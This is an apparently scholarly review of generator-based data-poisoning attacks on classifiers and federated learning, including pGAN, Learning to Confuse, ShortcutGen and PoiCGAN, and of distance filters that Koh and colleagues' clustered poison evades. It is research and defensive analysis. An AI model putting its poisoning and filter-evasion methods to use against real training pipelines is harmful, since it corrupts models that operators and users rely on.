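Engstrom and colleagues' attack adjusts the pixels of 1,000 particular images, so an attacker who wants to poison another 1,000 has to run it again. A generator, like the network that produces TGDA's poison, is meant to avoid this repetition. The attacker optimises the network's parameters instead of the pixels. After training, the network can turn any number of further images into poison with one forward pass each.

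### Sharing the cost among poison points

Write x_c = G(z, ψ), where G is the generator, z the ordinary image it receives, and ψ its parameters. The attacker's gradient with respect to ψ is then

∂L/∂ψ = Σ (∂x_c/∂ψ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂x_c

where the sum runs over the poison points. The first factor is ordinary backpropagation through the generator. The second is the metagradient, so the attacker still has to find out how training responds to the poison. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, treat generative attacks and bilevel optimisation as separate families, but a generator trained with this gradient is another way of solving the bilevel problem.

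The sum also means that an update to the generator can increase L overall while making some poison points less harmful. Suppose a very simple generator adds the same amount ψ to one pixel of three images, and the slopes of L with respect to that pixel are 0.02, 0.03 and −0.01. They add up to 0.04, so the attacker raises ψ, although this makes the third image slightly less harmful. A real generator can change each image differently, but the images still share its parameters.

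How much computation this saves depends on the number of points. If a separate optimisation takes six seconds per point and a generator takes two hours to train, the generator saves time only after about 1,200 points. The saving is smaller if the attacker would otherwise optimise the points together, because the points would then share most of the computation. The clearest advantage of a generator is that it can also handle images that arrive later.

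### Nudging one pixel at a time

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, considered systems that keep retraining on new data, such as a speech recogniser on a phone. Their attacker knows the structure and weights of a network that has already been trained, and submits a poison point with a false label. The network takes a training step on that point:

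w′ = w − η · ∂ℓ/∂w

where ℓ is the loss on the poison point. The attacker wants the new parameters w′ to give a high loss L on a group of normal images. By the chain rule, the gradient is

∂L/∂x_c = −η · (∂²ℓ/∂w∂x_c)ᵀ · ∂L/∂w′

This is unrolling with a single training step. Yang and colleagues derived it but considered the second derivative too difficult to compute for a neural network. Their "direct gradient method" instead starts from a normal image with a false label and tests one pixel at a time. The attacker changes the pixel slightly, updates the network again and measures L. The attacker then moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raised L, and repeats the process until L stops changing much. Each round takes 784 test updates for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, whose pixels each have three colour values, and after each update the attacker must measure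 the loss on the whole group of normal images.

### Steering a generator with a reward

To avoid optimising each poison point separately, Yang and colleagues generate the points with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. For MNIST, the autoencoder has two inner layers of 200 units. In each round, the attacker updates the victim once on the current poison point and computes the gradient of L with respect to the pixels of the normal images. The attacker then trains the autoencoder with this gradient, weighted by a reward based on the change in L since the previous round. The reward reinforces the last change if L rose and penalises it if L fell. The autoencoder then produces the next version of the poison point.

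The design is partly based on generative adversarial networks, and the paper calls the victim the "discriminator", although the victim does not distinguish generated images from real ones. A later attack, pGAN, adds a network to do this.

Yang and colleagues attacked a network with 64 hidden units that classified 96.8% of MNIST digits correctly, and a small convolutional network with 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used one poison point per attack and groups of 10, 100 or 1,000 normal images. The table gives the time per poison point and the lowest accuracy the victim reached:

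| Dataset and group size | Direct method, time | Direct method, accuracy | Generator, time | Generator, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 346 s | 8.8% | 3.9 s | 16.6% |
| MNIST, 100 | 36 s | 9.6% | 3.4 s | 17.0% |
| MNIST, 10 | 4.2 s | 9.7% | 3.8 s | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 3,448 s | 20.5% | 14.4 s | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 581 s | 20.9% | 11.7 s | 20.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 260 s | 20.8% | 12.6 s | 23.4% |

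With 1,000 normal images, the generator was 89 times faster than optimising each poison point separately on MNIST and 239 times faster on CIFAR-10. It did less damage than separate optimisation on MNIST and about as much on CIFAR-10, which Yang and colleagues took as a sign that the generator suits larger networks better.

### Is the speed-up real?

In their survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021) repeat the figure of 239 without questioning the baseline. They also give the "accuracy degradation" on MNIST as 91.1% for the direct method and 83.4% for the generator, but those are the error rates of the poisoned models. Accuracy actually fell by 88 and 80 percentage points.

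The baseline is very slow because it measures each pixel separately. Automatic differentiation gives the slopes for all pixels in one pass, much as it gives a Hessian-vector product. Muñoz-González and colleagues were already using it for poisoning in the same year. If one such pass takes five times as long as testing one pixel, which is a fairly pessimistic assumption, the direct method would take about 2 seconds per point on MNIST and 6 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than the generator on both datasets. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that the generator has little or no advantage over a well-implemented direct method.

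The direct method, the slow baseline, did not need 1,000 normal images. With 10, it took 4.2 seconds on MNIST and lowered accuracy to 9.7%, so it was nearly as fast as the generator and did more damage. Yang and colleagues prefer larger groups of images because the attack then progresses more steadily, but the final accuracies hardly differ.

The measured speed-up arises because each round takes one update of the victim instead of one per pixel. It doesn't come from sharing a trained generator among many points, since the algorithm, as printed, keeps updating the autoencoder until it has finished a single poison point.

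The generator's training signal also differs from the derivative the attacker needs. Yang and colleagues state that their method computes the second derivative implicitly, but the gradient with respect to the normal images shows how to change those images so that the current model misclassifies them. That is useful for evasion, but poisoning requires knowing how a change to the poison point would change the model. The two derivatives can have opposite signs. Take a model that predicts w · x, with w = 1 and a loss of half the squared error. The normal example has x = 1 and a target of 1, and the poison point has x_c = 1 and a false target of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update on the poison point moves w to 0.9. The slope of the normal example's loss is then −0.09 with respect to its own input, but +0.02 with respect to the poison point. Raising x_c would therefore increase the loss,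 but the generator's signal would lower x_c. The reward can penalise this mistake after the loss has fallen, which makes the method closer to guided trial and error than to following a gradient.

### What the victim does with the poison

A fall from 97% to 9% accuracy after one poison point looks far worse than any result attackers achieved against networks trained from scratch. This is probably mainly because the victim takes a step on the poison point alone, with no clean images in the same step to counteract it. If the step is large enough, the network may start to give nearly every image the attacker's label, and a model that gives every image the same label is right about 10% of the time on ten digits.

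The starting image supports this explanation, since in one test updating the network on that image lowered accuracy to about 70% before any optimisation. By contrast, 3% label flips hardly affected the three-layer network that Lu and colleagues trained from scratch on MNIST. The single-point experiment is therefore weak evidence of what happens when poison is a small part of an ordinary training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining on a much larger scale could weaken the attack.

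The starting image also mattered, with real digits raising the loss faster than random noise. When the attacker started from noise labelled 6, the direct method turned it into a blurry shape resembling a 6. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the most harmful image to look nothing like its label.

### Detecting the poison by its loss

The same paper proposes a detector for systems that keep retraining. It records the model's loss on each incoming training example and counts a warning if the loss exceeds a threshold. When the number of warnings exceeds a second threshold, the detector measures the model's accuracy on clean validation data. It raises an alarm if the accuracy is abnormal and otherwise resets the count to zero. This takes little extra computation because training already calculates the loss, and the detector checks accuracy only after enough warnings have accumulated.

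On MNIST, Yang and colleagues found a clear gap between the largest loss on normal data and the smallest loss on randomly chosen inputs with false labels. This is expected, because a well-trained model has a high loss on a mislabelled digit. The test is less informative about an attacker who knows about the detector and limits the loss of each poison point, or who uses correctly labelled images.

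In the experiments, one poison point was enough to ruin the model. A detector that waits for several warnings would therefore act too late, unless the operator has kept an earlier copy of the model to restore.

### Adding noise to the whole training set

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained a generator on the gradient that Yang and colleagues had considered too difficult to compute. The generator takes each clean training image and outputs faint noise, which the attacker adds to the image without changing its label. The generator's last layer limits the change to each pixel to ε, a fraction of the full brightness range. The goal is an indiscriminate attack, in which a classifier trained on the noised images does badly on clean ones.

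The obvious approach is to alternate between updating a classifier on the noised images and updating the generator. Feng and colleagues found that neither network converged. Instead, they keep the generator fixed while a classifier trains, and update it afterwards:

1. Train a classifier from a new random start on the noised images, and record its parameters and the batch of images at every step.
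2. Go back to each recorded step, take one step of training on the noised batch, and measure the new parameters' loss on clean images.
3. Differentiate that loss through the single training step and the generator, and change the generator's parameters to raise it.

They repeat this 500 times. The look-ahead is shorter than MetaPoison's two steps but, as in MetaPoison, it starts from many stages of training. For a small learning rate, the method turns the gradient of the noised images away from the gradient of the clean ones, so training on the noised images does little to reduce the loss on the clean ones.

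Feng and colleagues also give a version that avoids storing the whole run by keeping two copies of the generator. One stays fixed and supplies the noise for the classifier, while the other learns as the classifier trains. At the end of the run, the updated copy replaces the fixed one.

They repeated each experiment ten times. The ImageNet test used only two classes, a songbird called the bulbul and jellyfish, with 2,600 training images and 100 test images:

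| Dataset | Largest change per pixel (ε) | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after training on noised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32% | 0.25% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28% | 28.77% |

On the two ImageNet classes, the poisoned classifier did little better than guessing. On MNIST it scored far below the 10% that guessing would give, so it must have learned something systematically wrong. The MNIST noise was also by far the strongest, and the damage rose suddenly when ε exceeded 0.15. The noise also worked against other kinds of classifier, including random forests and support vector machines on MNIST.

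The same method can produce an error-specific attack if the attacker uses false labels in step 2 and lowers the loss on them. Feng and colleagues tried to make an MNIST classifier read every digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0, and the classifier did so for 80% of test images.

### Why altering everything is different

Feng and colleagues also tested the classifiers on only the noise that the generator produced for each test image. The classifiers still predicted the image's true label in 95% of cases on MNIST, 93% on ImageNet and 73% on CIFAR-10. The generator had learned to recognise an image's class and encode it in the noise, and the classifiers had learned to predict the class from that signal, which clean images don't contain.

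*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) found the same pattern in other attacks of this kind. The noise was linearly separable by class, so a linear classifier could tell the classes apart from the noise alone. Artificial noise with this property was enough for the attack to work, and it could be produced about ten times faster than the noise in existing attacks. An attacker who can alter all the training data may therefore not need metagradients.

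But the shortcut fails if the training set contains enough clean images, because the classifier then has to learn what the objects look like. Lu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They compared error-minimising noise, which makes the training images as easy as possible to fit, with a simplified version of TGDA that has no explicit limit on the size of the changes:

| Share of training images altered | Accuracy with error-minimising noise | Accuracy with simplified TGDA |
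|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.22% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.80% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 91.85% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 85.77% |
| 100% | 19.93% | 16.65% |

Most of the damage appears only when the attacker also alters the last fifth of the images. When the attacker instead added 3 poison points for every 100 clean ones, error-minimising noise lowered accuracy by 0.19 percentage points, while the full version of TGDA lowered it by 5.5. Feng and colleagues' results therefore can't be compared with those of attacks on 1% or 3% of the data. An attacker who only adds points can't poison the whole training set, since even adding one for every clean point makes it only half poison.

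Feng and colleagues did not claim to solve the small-share problem. Their example is an organisation that releases data for peer assessment but does not want recipients to build a good model from it. Later researchers call such data "unlearnable examples" and propose them as a way for people to protect their photographs. Altering everything is realistic for the owner of a complete dataset, but much less so for an outsider or for one person whose photographs are collected with everyone else's.

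### Can the generator be reused?

A NeurIPS reviewer of Feng and colleagues' *Learning to Confuse* (2019) pointed out that the paper compared its method with no other approach. Later comparisons gave mixed results. For *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators* (2022), van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues ran Feng and colleagues' original code on CIFAR-10, and training the generator took ten days on one GPU. That is about 17 seconds for each of the 50,000 images, so the attack still required a lot of computation.

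The paper's own generator, ShortcutGen, took two hours. It trains against a single classifier with random parameters that never change, so there is no inner training problem to differentiate through. The generator produces noise that makes the correct label easy for this untrained network to predict. With a well-trained classifier instead, the noise lowered the victim's accuracy by only 2%, perhaps because the generator then reinforced real features of the objects.

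After 60 epochs, a ResNet-18 had 10% accuracy with ShortcutGen and 13% with Feng and colleagues' method, compared with 94% when trained on clean data. However, the model was more accurate earlier in training. A victim with clean validation data could have stopped at 61% accuracy under ShortcutGen but only 33% under the older attack, so the older attack's ten days of training gave it some protection against early stopping.

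Neither generator worked well on other kinds of images. Van Vlijmen and colleagues used the generators trained on CIFAR-10 to add noise to MNIST and to a subset of ImageNet. With Feng and colleagues' generator, victim models still reached 97% accuracy on MNIST and 84% on the ImageNet subset, compared with 90% on that subset after clean training. A generator can save work on new images, but apparently only if they resemble its training images.

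In *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, Liu, Wang and Gao (2024) tested an easier kind of reuse, on new images from the same dataset. This matters for protecting a growing collection, because a few new clean images can undo the effect of altering all the old ones. Their method updates the generator and a classifier together, pushing the classifier to do badly on clean images while keeping it close to what training on the noised images would produce. They measure how close it is by running ten more training steps and seeing how far the training loss falls, which needs only first derivatives.

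When the generator was trained on all the CIFAR-10 training images, a ResNet-18 reached 13% accuracy, compared with 23% under Feng and colleagues' attack and 10% under error-minimising noise. When the generator was trained on 60% of the images and then added noise to all of them, accuracy was still only about 20%. The generator needed just one forward pass for each of the remaining 40%, which it had not trained on.

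## How does pGAN trade damage against detection?

Feng and colleagues kept their noise faint by capping the change to each pixel. A cap limits how far an image moves from its original but does not measure whether the result looks normal for its label. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, train another network to judge that. In their attack, pGAN, the generator must produce points that pass as genuine and that the victim's model fits badly. The attacker sets the balance between these two aims.

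### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial example, such as an image of a digit. The discriminator D receives a real or an artificial example and outputs the probability that it is real. Training the discriminator raises

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

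on average over real examples x and random lists z, while training the generator lowers it. If the discriminator gives real images a probability of 0.9 and artificial ones 0.2, the total is about −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator can do no better than 0.5 for every image, the total falls to −1.39. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label, so a user can ask the generator for a 5.

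The generator learns by backpropagation through the discriminator, which shows how each pixel affects the discriminator's output. Early in training this signal can be very weak. When the discriminator gives an artificial image a 0.01 probability of being real, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw output is only 0.01 in size, while the slope of log D is 0.99. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore follow the common practice of training the generator to raise log D, which serves the same purpose.

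### Three networks and two weights

pGAN adds a classifier C, which stands in for the victim. The attacker chooses a label for the poison, for example 5. For MNIST, the generator turns 100 random numbers into the 784 pixels of an image, so it needs no original to alter. The discriminator learns to tell these images from genuine 5s. The classifier trains on a mixture of poison points and genuine images of every class.

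The attacker sets two weights between 0 and 1, which have nothing to do with the dual variables and damping constants that earlier sections wrote with the same letters. The weight λ is the share of poison in the classifier's training loss:

λ · (loss on poison points) + (1 − λ) · (loss on genuine data)

The weight α sets how much evading detection matters compared with doing damage. Training the generator lowers

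α · log(1 − D(G(z))) − (1 − α) · λ · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is the classifier's loss on a poison point with the label that the attacker gave it. With α = 1 this is an ordinary conditional GAN, and with α = 0 the discriminator has no influence.

Suppose that the generator could produce either of two images labelled 5. One looks like a normal 5, and the other looks partly like a 3. With λ = 0.45, the generator's objective takes these values, where lower is better for the attacker:

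| Image | Probability of being genuine | Classifier's loss | Objective, α = 0.1 | Objective, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.63 |
| Between 3 and 5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

A generator with α = 0.1 would learn to make the ambiguous image, and one with α = 0.9 would learn to make the normal 5.

The choice also depends on λ. With α = 0.2, the ambiguous image scores better at λ = 0.45, but the normal 5 scores better at λ = 0.05, because the small λ shrinks the reward for damage. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore recommend a large λ while training the generator, even for an attacker who plans to submit only a little poison. In most of their experiments, λ was 0.9 times the share of the poisoned class in the data, or about 0.45 for two classes of equal size. The attack did less damage with smaller values of λ when they poisoned 20% of a victim's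 training set.

One round of training on MNIST has three steps:

1. Update the discriminator four times, using new poison points and genuine images of the poisoned class.
2. Update the classifier four times, using new poison points and genuine images of all classes.
3. Hold both of these networks fixed and update the generator once.

(The printed algorithm departs from the objective in two places. It leaves λ out of the generator's update, and it would train the discriminator to accept poison as genuine, which must be a misprint.)

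pGAN's poison is supposed to differ from genuine data, so the discriminator should always do better than chance. One therefore cannot decide when to stop training by watching whether the discriminator's accuracy falls towards 50%, as one can with an ordinary GAN.

### What α does to the poison

Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrate the effect of α with two slightly overlapping clouds of points in a plane, one green and one blue, each with 500 training points. The classifier is logistic regression, λ is 0.8, and the poison points are labeled green.

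With α = 1, the poison points spread over the same region as the green ones. With α = 0.2, they shift towards the region where green and blue overlap, but most are still too close to genuine green points to stand out. With α = 0, they land far from the overlap. Logistic regression's loss on a point far on the wrong side of the boundary grows roughly in proportion to its distance, so without a discriminator the generator always gains by moving the poison further out. The paper notes that a non-linear classifier would give a very different result.

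The researchers then trained a fresh classifier on 40 genuine points and 8 poison points. Poison made with α = 0 was very effective, but poison made with any weight on avoiding detection had little effect. They attribute this to the problem having only two features and two classes that a straight line separates fairly well. We can therefore learn from this example where the generator puts its poison, but little about how much harm inconspicuous poison can do.

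### Why a high loss on the poison is not the same as damage

The classifier's loss on genuine data does not depend directly on the generator's output, so it drops out of the generator's update. Apart from the discriminator's verdict, only the loss on the poison points themselves remains. For a single poison point, the generator's signal is

∂ℓ(x_c, w)/∂x_c, with the classifier's parameters w held fixed,

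whereas a bilevel attack follows the metagradient

(∂ŵ/∂x_c)ᵀ · ∂L/∂ŵ.

pGAN computes neither of these two factors. Because the classifier keeps training, the generator always works against fairly recent parameters, but its gradient contains no information about how they would change if the poison did. pGAN therefore sidesteps the bilevel problem and doesn't solve it. Muñoz-González and colleagues themselves describe the version with α = 0 as a suboptimal approximation of the bilevel attacks.

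Raising the loss on the poison does help the attacker if the classifier can fit the poison only by getting genuine data wrong. An image between a 3 and a 5, labelled 5, has a high loss at first. The classifier can reduce that loss by moving its boundary towards the 3s, but it then misreads some genuine 3s. The earlier one-parameter example behaves the same way. The poison point's own loss is ½(w − x_c)², so when x_c = 3 and the trained parameter w is 2, its slope with respect to x_c is 1. The attacker's true gradient is 0.5. Both are positive, so following either one raises x_c.

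The generator can raise the loss on the poison without harming predictions on clean images if the classifier can fit the poison without changing anything else. Suppose that one corner pixel is black in every clean image, and that a poison point is black everywhere except in that corner. In a linear model without a constant term, this poison point changes only the weight on the corner pixel. The generator can keep raising the loss on the poison, and the classifier can keep adjusting that weight to lower it, without changing any prediction on clean images.

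The two gradients can also point in different directions. In the earlier support vector machine with four training points, the poison point sits at (0.5, q). As q rises from 0 to 1, the validation loss rises from 0 to 1, but the trained model's loss on the poison point falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The poison point does its damage by tilting the boundary, which also makes the model fit that point better. At q = 1, the true gradient points straight up, but an attacker who raised the poison point's own loss would move it down and to the right, which reduces the damage.

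### Two digits and two kinds of shoe

To test whether pGAN's objective is good enough, Muñoz-González and colleagues ran experiments on two pairs of classes: the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, and sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. They labelled the poison as 5 in the first pair and as ankle boot in the second. They trained five generators for each value of α and averaged the results over ten runs per generator.

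The victim was a fully connected network with about 1.3 million parameters, trained on 500 images per class. To keep the classes balanced, the researchers replaced genuine images of the poisoned class with poison. When poison made up 40% of the training set, 400 of the 500 images labelled 5 came from the generator. Before training the victim, they ran the data through an outlier filter for each class. The filter measured each image's distance to its five nearest neighbours among 20 trusted images, and its threshold kept 95% of genuine images.

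On the digits, the attack did the most damage with α = 0.1, the smallest value in this test. The error rose from 2.5% without poison to over 12% with 40% poison. On the shoes, α = 0.1 also did the most damage, but the attack had a smaller effect even though the clean error was higher, at 4.75%. The researchers suggest that vulnerability depends on the shape of the classification problem as well as on how far apart the classes are.

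The images suggest how the poison works. Many poison digits combine features of a 3 and a 5 and differ from a genuine 5 only in the upper stroke. The poison boots look like high-top sneakers or low ankle boots, and some genuine images in the collection are just as hard to classify.

### What the filter removed

When α was 0.1 or more, the filter rejected a smaller fraction of the poison digits than of the genuine ones, both at the threshold that kept 95% of genuine images and at a stricter one that kept 90%. Filtering therefore slightly increased the share of poison in the training set. Genuine handwriting includes some unusual 5s, which the filter discards. The generator had learned to avoid unusual-looking images by training against the discriminator, although it had not trained against this filter.

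Even with α = 0, the filter did not reject a very high fraction of the poison. An image that looks like a 3 is fairly close to many 5s in pixel distance, so the result may partly reflect the choice of two similar digits and is weaker evidence about classes that look less alike.

### How strong is pGAN compared with simpler attacks?

Muñoz-González and colleagues compared pGAN with a label-flipping attack that relabelled the digits closest to the average image of the other class. Random flips would be an unfair baseline under a filter, because many of the mislabelled images would be outliers. pGAN raised the overall error more than the selected flips did. It mainly made the classifier read 3s as 5s, while the flips increased errors in both directions.

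This comparison is useful for an attacker who expects a filter. The researchers expect ordinary label flipping to do more damage than pGAN when there is no defence, so the generator's advantage is that it does some damage with a low risk of detection. They did not test simple blends of 3s and 5s. Doing so would show how much of the effect requires a trained generator.

The paper also does not directly compare pGAN with a bilevel attack, so it is unclear how much more damage pGAN would do if it accounted for the victim's response. Muñoz-González and colleagues considered the 2017 back-gradient attack too computationally demanding for networks and datasets of this size.

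Like the back-gradient attack, pGAN had less effect on overall error as the training set grew. With the share of poison fixed at 20%, the gap in error between the poisoned and clean classifiers narrowed as the training set went from 1,000 to 10,000 images.

The attack did better when the researchers aimed to make a ten-digit classifier mistake one digit for another. They trained the generator against a surrogate that only distinguished 3s from 5s, then used the poison on a larger network that classified all ten digits and had 10,000 training images. With 4% poison, the share of 3s that the larger network classified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%. The poison amounted to 400 images, which is a lot for one label, since only about 900 of every 10,000 MNIST digits are 5s. But an attacker who wants this particular error doesn't need to influence the other classes, and the overall error rose only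 slightly, which makes the attack harder to notice.

### Matching the features of another class

*DeepPoison* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a generator to add faint changes to ordinary images. Its objective favors altered images that pass the discriminator, differ little from the originals in their pixels, and have features resembling those of another class. A fixed, pretrained network computes the features, so the generator again receives no information about how the victim's training would respond to them.

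The generator added features of 9s to MNIST images of 4s, and one person's features to photographs of another. The attacker does not need to alter anything at test time, because genuine images can trigger the error. On the face datasets, the success rate reached 91.74% with 7% poison. Experiments on MNIST suggest that the attack works better between similar classes, as one would expect if the generator has to hide one class's features in an image of another.

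Chen and colleagues report higher success rates than seven earlier attacks, but their significance tests do not support this. They start from the hypothesis that their attack is worse than a rival, and treat a p-value above 0.05 as proof that this hypothesis is false. A large p-value means only that there is too little evidence to reject the hypothesis. Seven of their eight p-values are above 0.05, so those seven tests do not show an advantage.

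### Imitating a classifier's natural mistakes

In *CLPA*, Zhao and Lao (2022) try to lower overall accuracy with generated images whose labels look correct. They start from the fact that every classifier misclassifies some ordinary inputs, which they call "natural poisoned data". They train a GAN in two phases and use a triplet loss to make its output resemble these inputs. This loss compares three examples at a time and moves the first closer to the second than to the third.

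Zhao and Lao report that their attack, CLPA, works on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against several kinds of model. They also report that the poisoned images look plausible to people and get past a defence that uses singular value decomposition to look for unusual directions in the data. They describe CLPA as the first clean-label attack on overall accuracy, but Feng and colleagues had already lowered accuracy without changing labels in 2019, although they altered the whole training set.

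Images of this kind may not harm a model. A correctly labelled image that the current model misclassifies has a high loss, but training on it could correct a real weakness. As with pGAN, a high loss on the poison doesn't guarantee lower accuracy on clean data, so a convincing test has to retrain the victim and measure its accuracy.

### Generating data that the attacker cannot see

GANs are also used in federated learning, where many participants, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which averages them. A malicious client can poison its own data but cannot see anyone else's.

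*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) describes an early attack in which the attacker first takes part as a normal client and trains a GAN to imitate the other clients' data. The shared model can act as the discriminator, so the attacker doesn't need examples of those data. The attacker then turns the imitations into poisoned data, trains on them and sends the server an enlarged update. The generator is trained to produce realistic data, and the damage comes from how the attacker uses its output. According to *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020), the attack harms the shared model's performance on the target class but not on other tasks.

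*Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to clients that each hold only some of the ten digits. A conditional GAN generates the missing digits, and the attacker gives them wrong labels. Zhao and colleagues also report an attack on a cloud-service recommender in which GAN-generated records of user activity distorted the rankings.

*A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (2024) introduces *VagueGAN*, which controls the trade-off between damage and stealth through the discriminator. The attacker weakens the discriminator so that the generator can fool it with less realistic images. The degree of weakening plays a role similar to α in pGAN, but the generator's objective contains no term for damage.

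### A discriminator with false labels

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, also leave damage out of the generator's objective. Instead, they change what the discriminator learns to accept. Suppose the attacker wants the shared model to classify scratches as stains. The discriminator's training set then contains:

- real scratches labelled as stains, which it should accept;
- real images of other classes with their correct labels, which it should accept;
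- generated images labelled as stains, which it should reject.

The generator has to produce scratches when given the label "stain" to pass this discriminator, so every image it generates has the false label the attacker wants.

Liu and colleagues tested this on images of steel defects, faulty power-line parts and material textures. They simulated 20 clients, 40% of them malicious, over 200 rounds. From round 50, the malicious clients trained only on poisoned data. On average, the shared model labelled 83.97% of source-class images as the target class. This success rate was between 15.6 and 30.8 percentage points higher than those of the rival attacks, although the abstract wrongly presents 83.97% as the improvement. The model's overall accuracy fell by about 8.9 percentage points, compared with over 20 for the rival attacks.

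When the server used defences that limit or discard unusual updates, the attack's average success rate was still 67%, while the rival attacks fell to between 16% and 30%. These results are strong, but the attacker controlled a far larger share of the training than in most attacks on a central dataset, and each malicious client could fill its whole local dataset with poisoned examples.

The best generator was only partly trained. On the texture images, the attack's success rate rose and then fell as the number of training rounds increased. At 200 rounds it was 80%, with overall accuracy close to 90%. Liu and colleagues explain that with too little training, the images lack clear features of the source class, so the victim cannot learn to connect those features with the false label. With too much training, the images become almost identical to real ones, and the attack becomes ordinary label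 flipping, which conflicts more with what the model learns from honest clients.

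## Do optimised poison points survive filtering and regularisation?

pGAN gives up some damage so that its poison looks normal. An attacker who only follows the gradient of the validation loss makes no such trade, and against a linear classifier this gradient tends to lead away from the genuine data. Take a classifier with one weight, w = 1, trained on half the squared error, and a poison point labelled −1. At x_c = 2 the error is 3, and the point's pull on the weight, which is the error times x_c, is 6. At x_c = 4 the error is 5 and the pull is 20. An attacker with few points therefore gains by placing them as far out as the permitted feature values allow.

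*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one poison point among 50 genuine ones in a plane. The attack moved the point to the edge of the permitted square, as in Biggio and colleagues' toy example, far from the genuine points with the same label. A defender can look for such points before training.

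### Filtering by distance

The defence works much like the filter in the pGAN experiments. It needs some trusted examples, and it removes new training examples that lie too far from their fifth-nearest trusted neighbour of the same class.

Paudice and colleagues tested this on linear classifiers, with one poison point added for every five clean ones:

| Dataset | Clean error | Error with poison | Error after filtering |
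|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, 200 training emails | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| MNIST, 7 against 1, 800 training images | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

The filter undid almost all the damage on Spambase and most of it on MNIST, but the defender had as many trusted examples as training examples. Training on 800 clean digits gives an error of 3.7%, so a defender with 800 trusted, labelled digits would do better to train on those alone. The filter is useful only if it also works with far fewer trusted examples.

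Label flips were harder to catch than the optimised points. On Spambase, they raised the error to 18.0% without a filter, slightly less than the optimised points did, but with a filter the error was still 14.9%, compared with about 11.6% for the optimised points. pGAN's more realistic poison also got past this kind of filter.

### Writing the filter into the attack

An attacker who expects a filter can search only among points that it would accept. Koh and colleagues write this as

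maximise L(D_val, ŵ) over x_c in F,

where F is the region that the filter accepts. After each gradient step, the attacker moves the poison point to the nearest position in F, much as earlier attackers reset pixels that had left the permitted range. The exact region depends on the training data, including the poison, but a small share of poison barely moves the average of a class. The attacker can therefore calculate F from the clean data.

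They considered five filters, none of which uses trusted data:

| What the filter removes | How the attacker gets past it |
|---|---|
| Points far from the average of their class | Constraint on position |
| Points far from that average along the line between the two classes | Constraint on position |
| Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Clustering, or a constraint on the loss under the intended bad model |
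| Points with a large component outside the main directions of the data | Clustering |
| Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Clustering |

Clustering means putting many poison points in nearly the same place. If six points coincide, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so the last filter keeps them all, however far they are from the genuine data. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy. Clustering need not weaken the attack, since two distinct poison points are enough against two-class support vector machines and logistic regression.

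Clustering the poison points works because the filter counts other poison points as neighbours. The filter in Paudice and colleagues' experiments measures distances only to trusted examples, so clustering would not help against it. The attack is strong evidence against filters fitted to untrusted data, but it does not show how well a filter with a small trusted set would work.

Text is also difficult to poison because word counts must be whole numbers. The attacker can optimise fractional counts and round them at random, so that 0.5 becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. But this rounding raises the average square of the count from 0.25 to 0.5. Over thousands of words, such increases can push an email outside the permitted distance from its class average. Koh and colleagues' constraint therefore includes the expected increase.

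### How much damage remains under the constraints?

Koh and colleagues tested attacks on linear support vector machines. The attacker added 3% poison, and the defender removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. They ran each filter separately and judged the attack by the filter that limited it most. The error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, which has 4,137 training emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, which has 25,000 training film reviews. On all ten MNIST digits, it rose from 7.5% to 13.7% under the filter that removes badly fitted points.

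Both ideas were necessary. Without clustering, the gradient attack reached at most 11% error on Enron under two of the filters. An older attack, which adds the points the current model fits worst, reached only 10% because the loss filter removed those points. The improved version, called the min-max attack, avoided this by adding only points that the intended bad model would fit well, and it produced the 24% error.

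The constraints make a gradient attack slower, since each step requires a projection onto F as well as a product with the inverse Hessian. The gradient attack took 286 minutes to reach 17% error on Enron, even with a GPU for part of the work. The KKT attack, which fixes the bad model in advance, took 27 seconds. IMDB has almost 90,000 features and was too large for the gradient attack.

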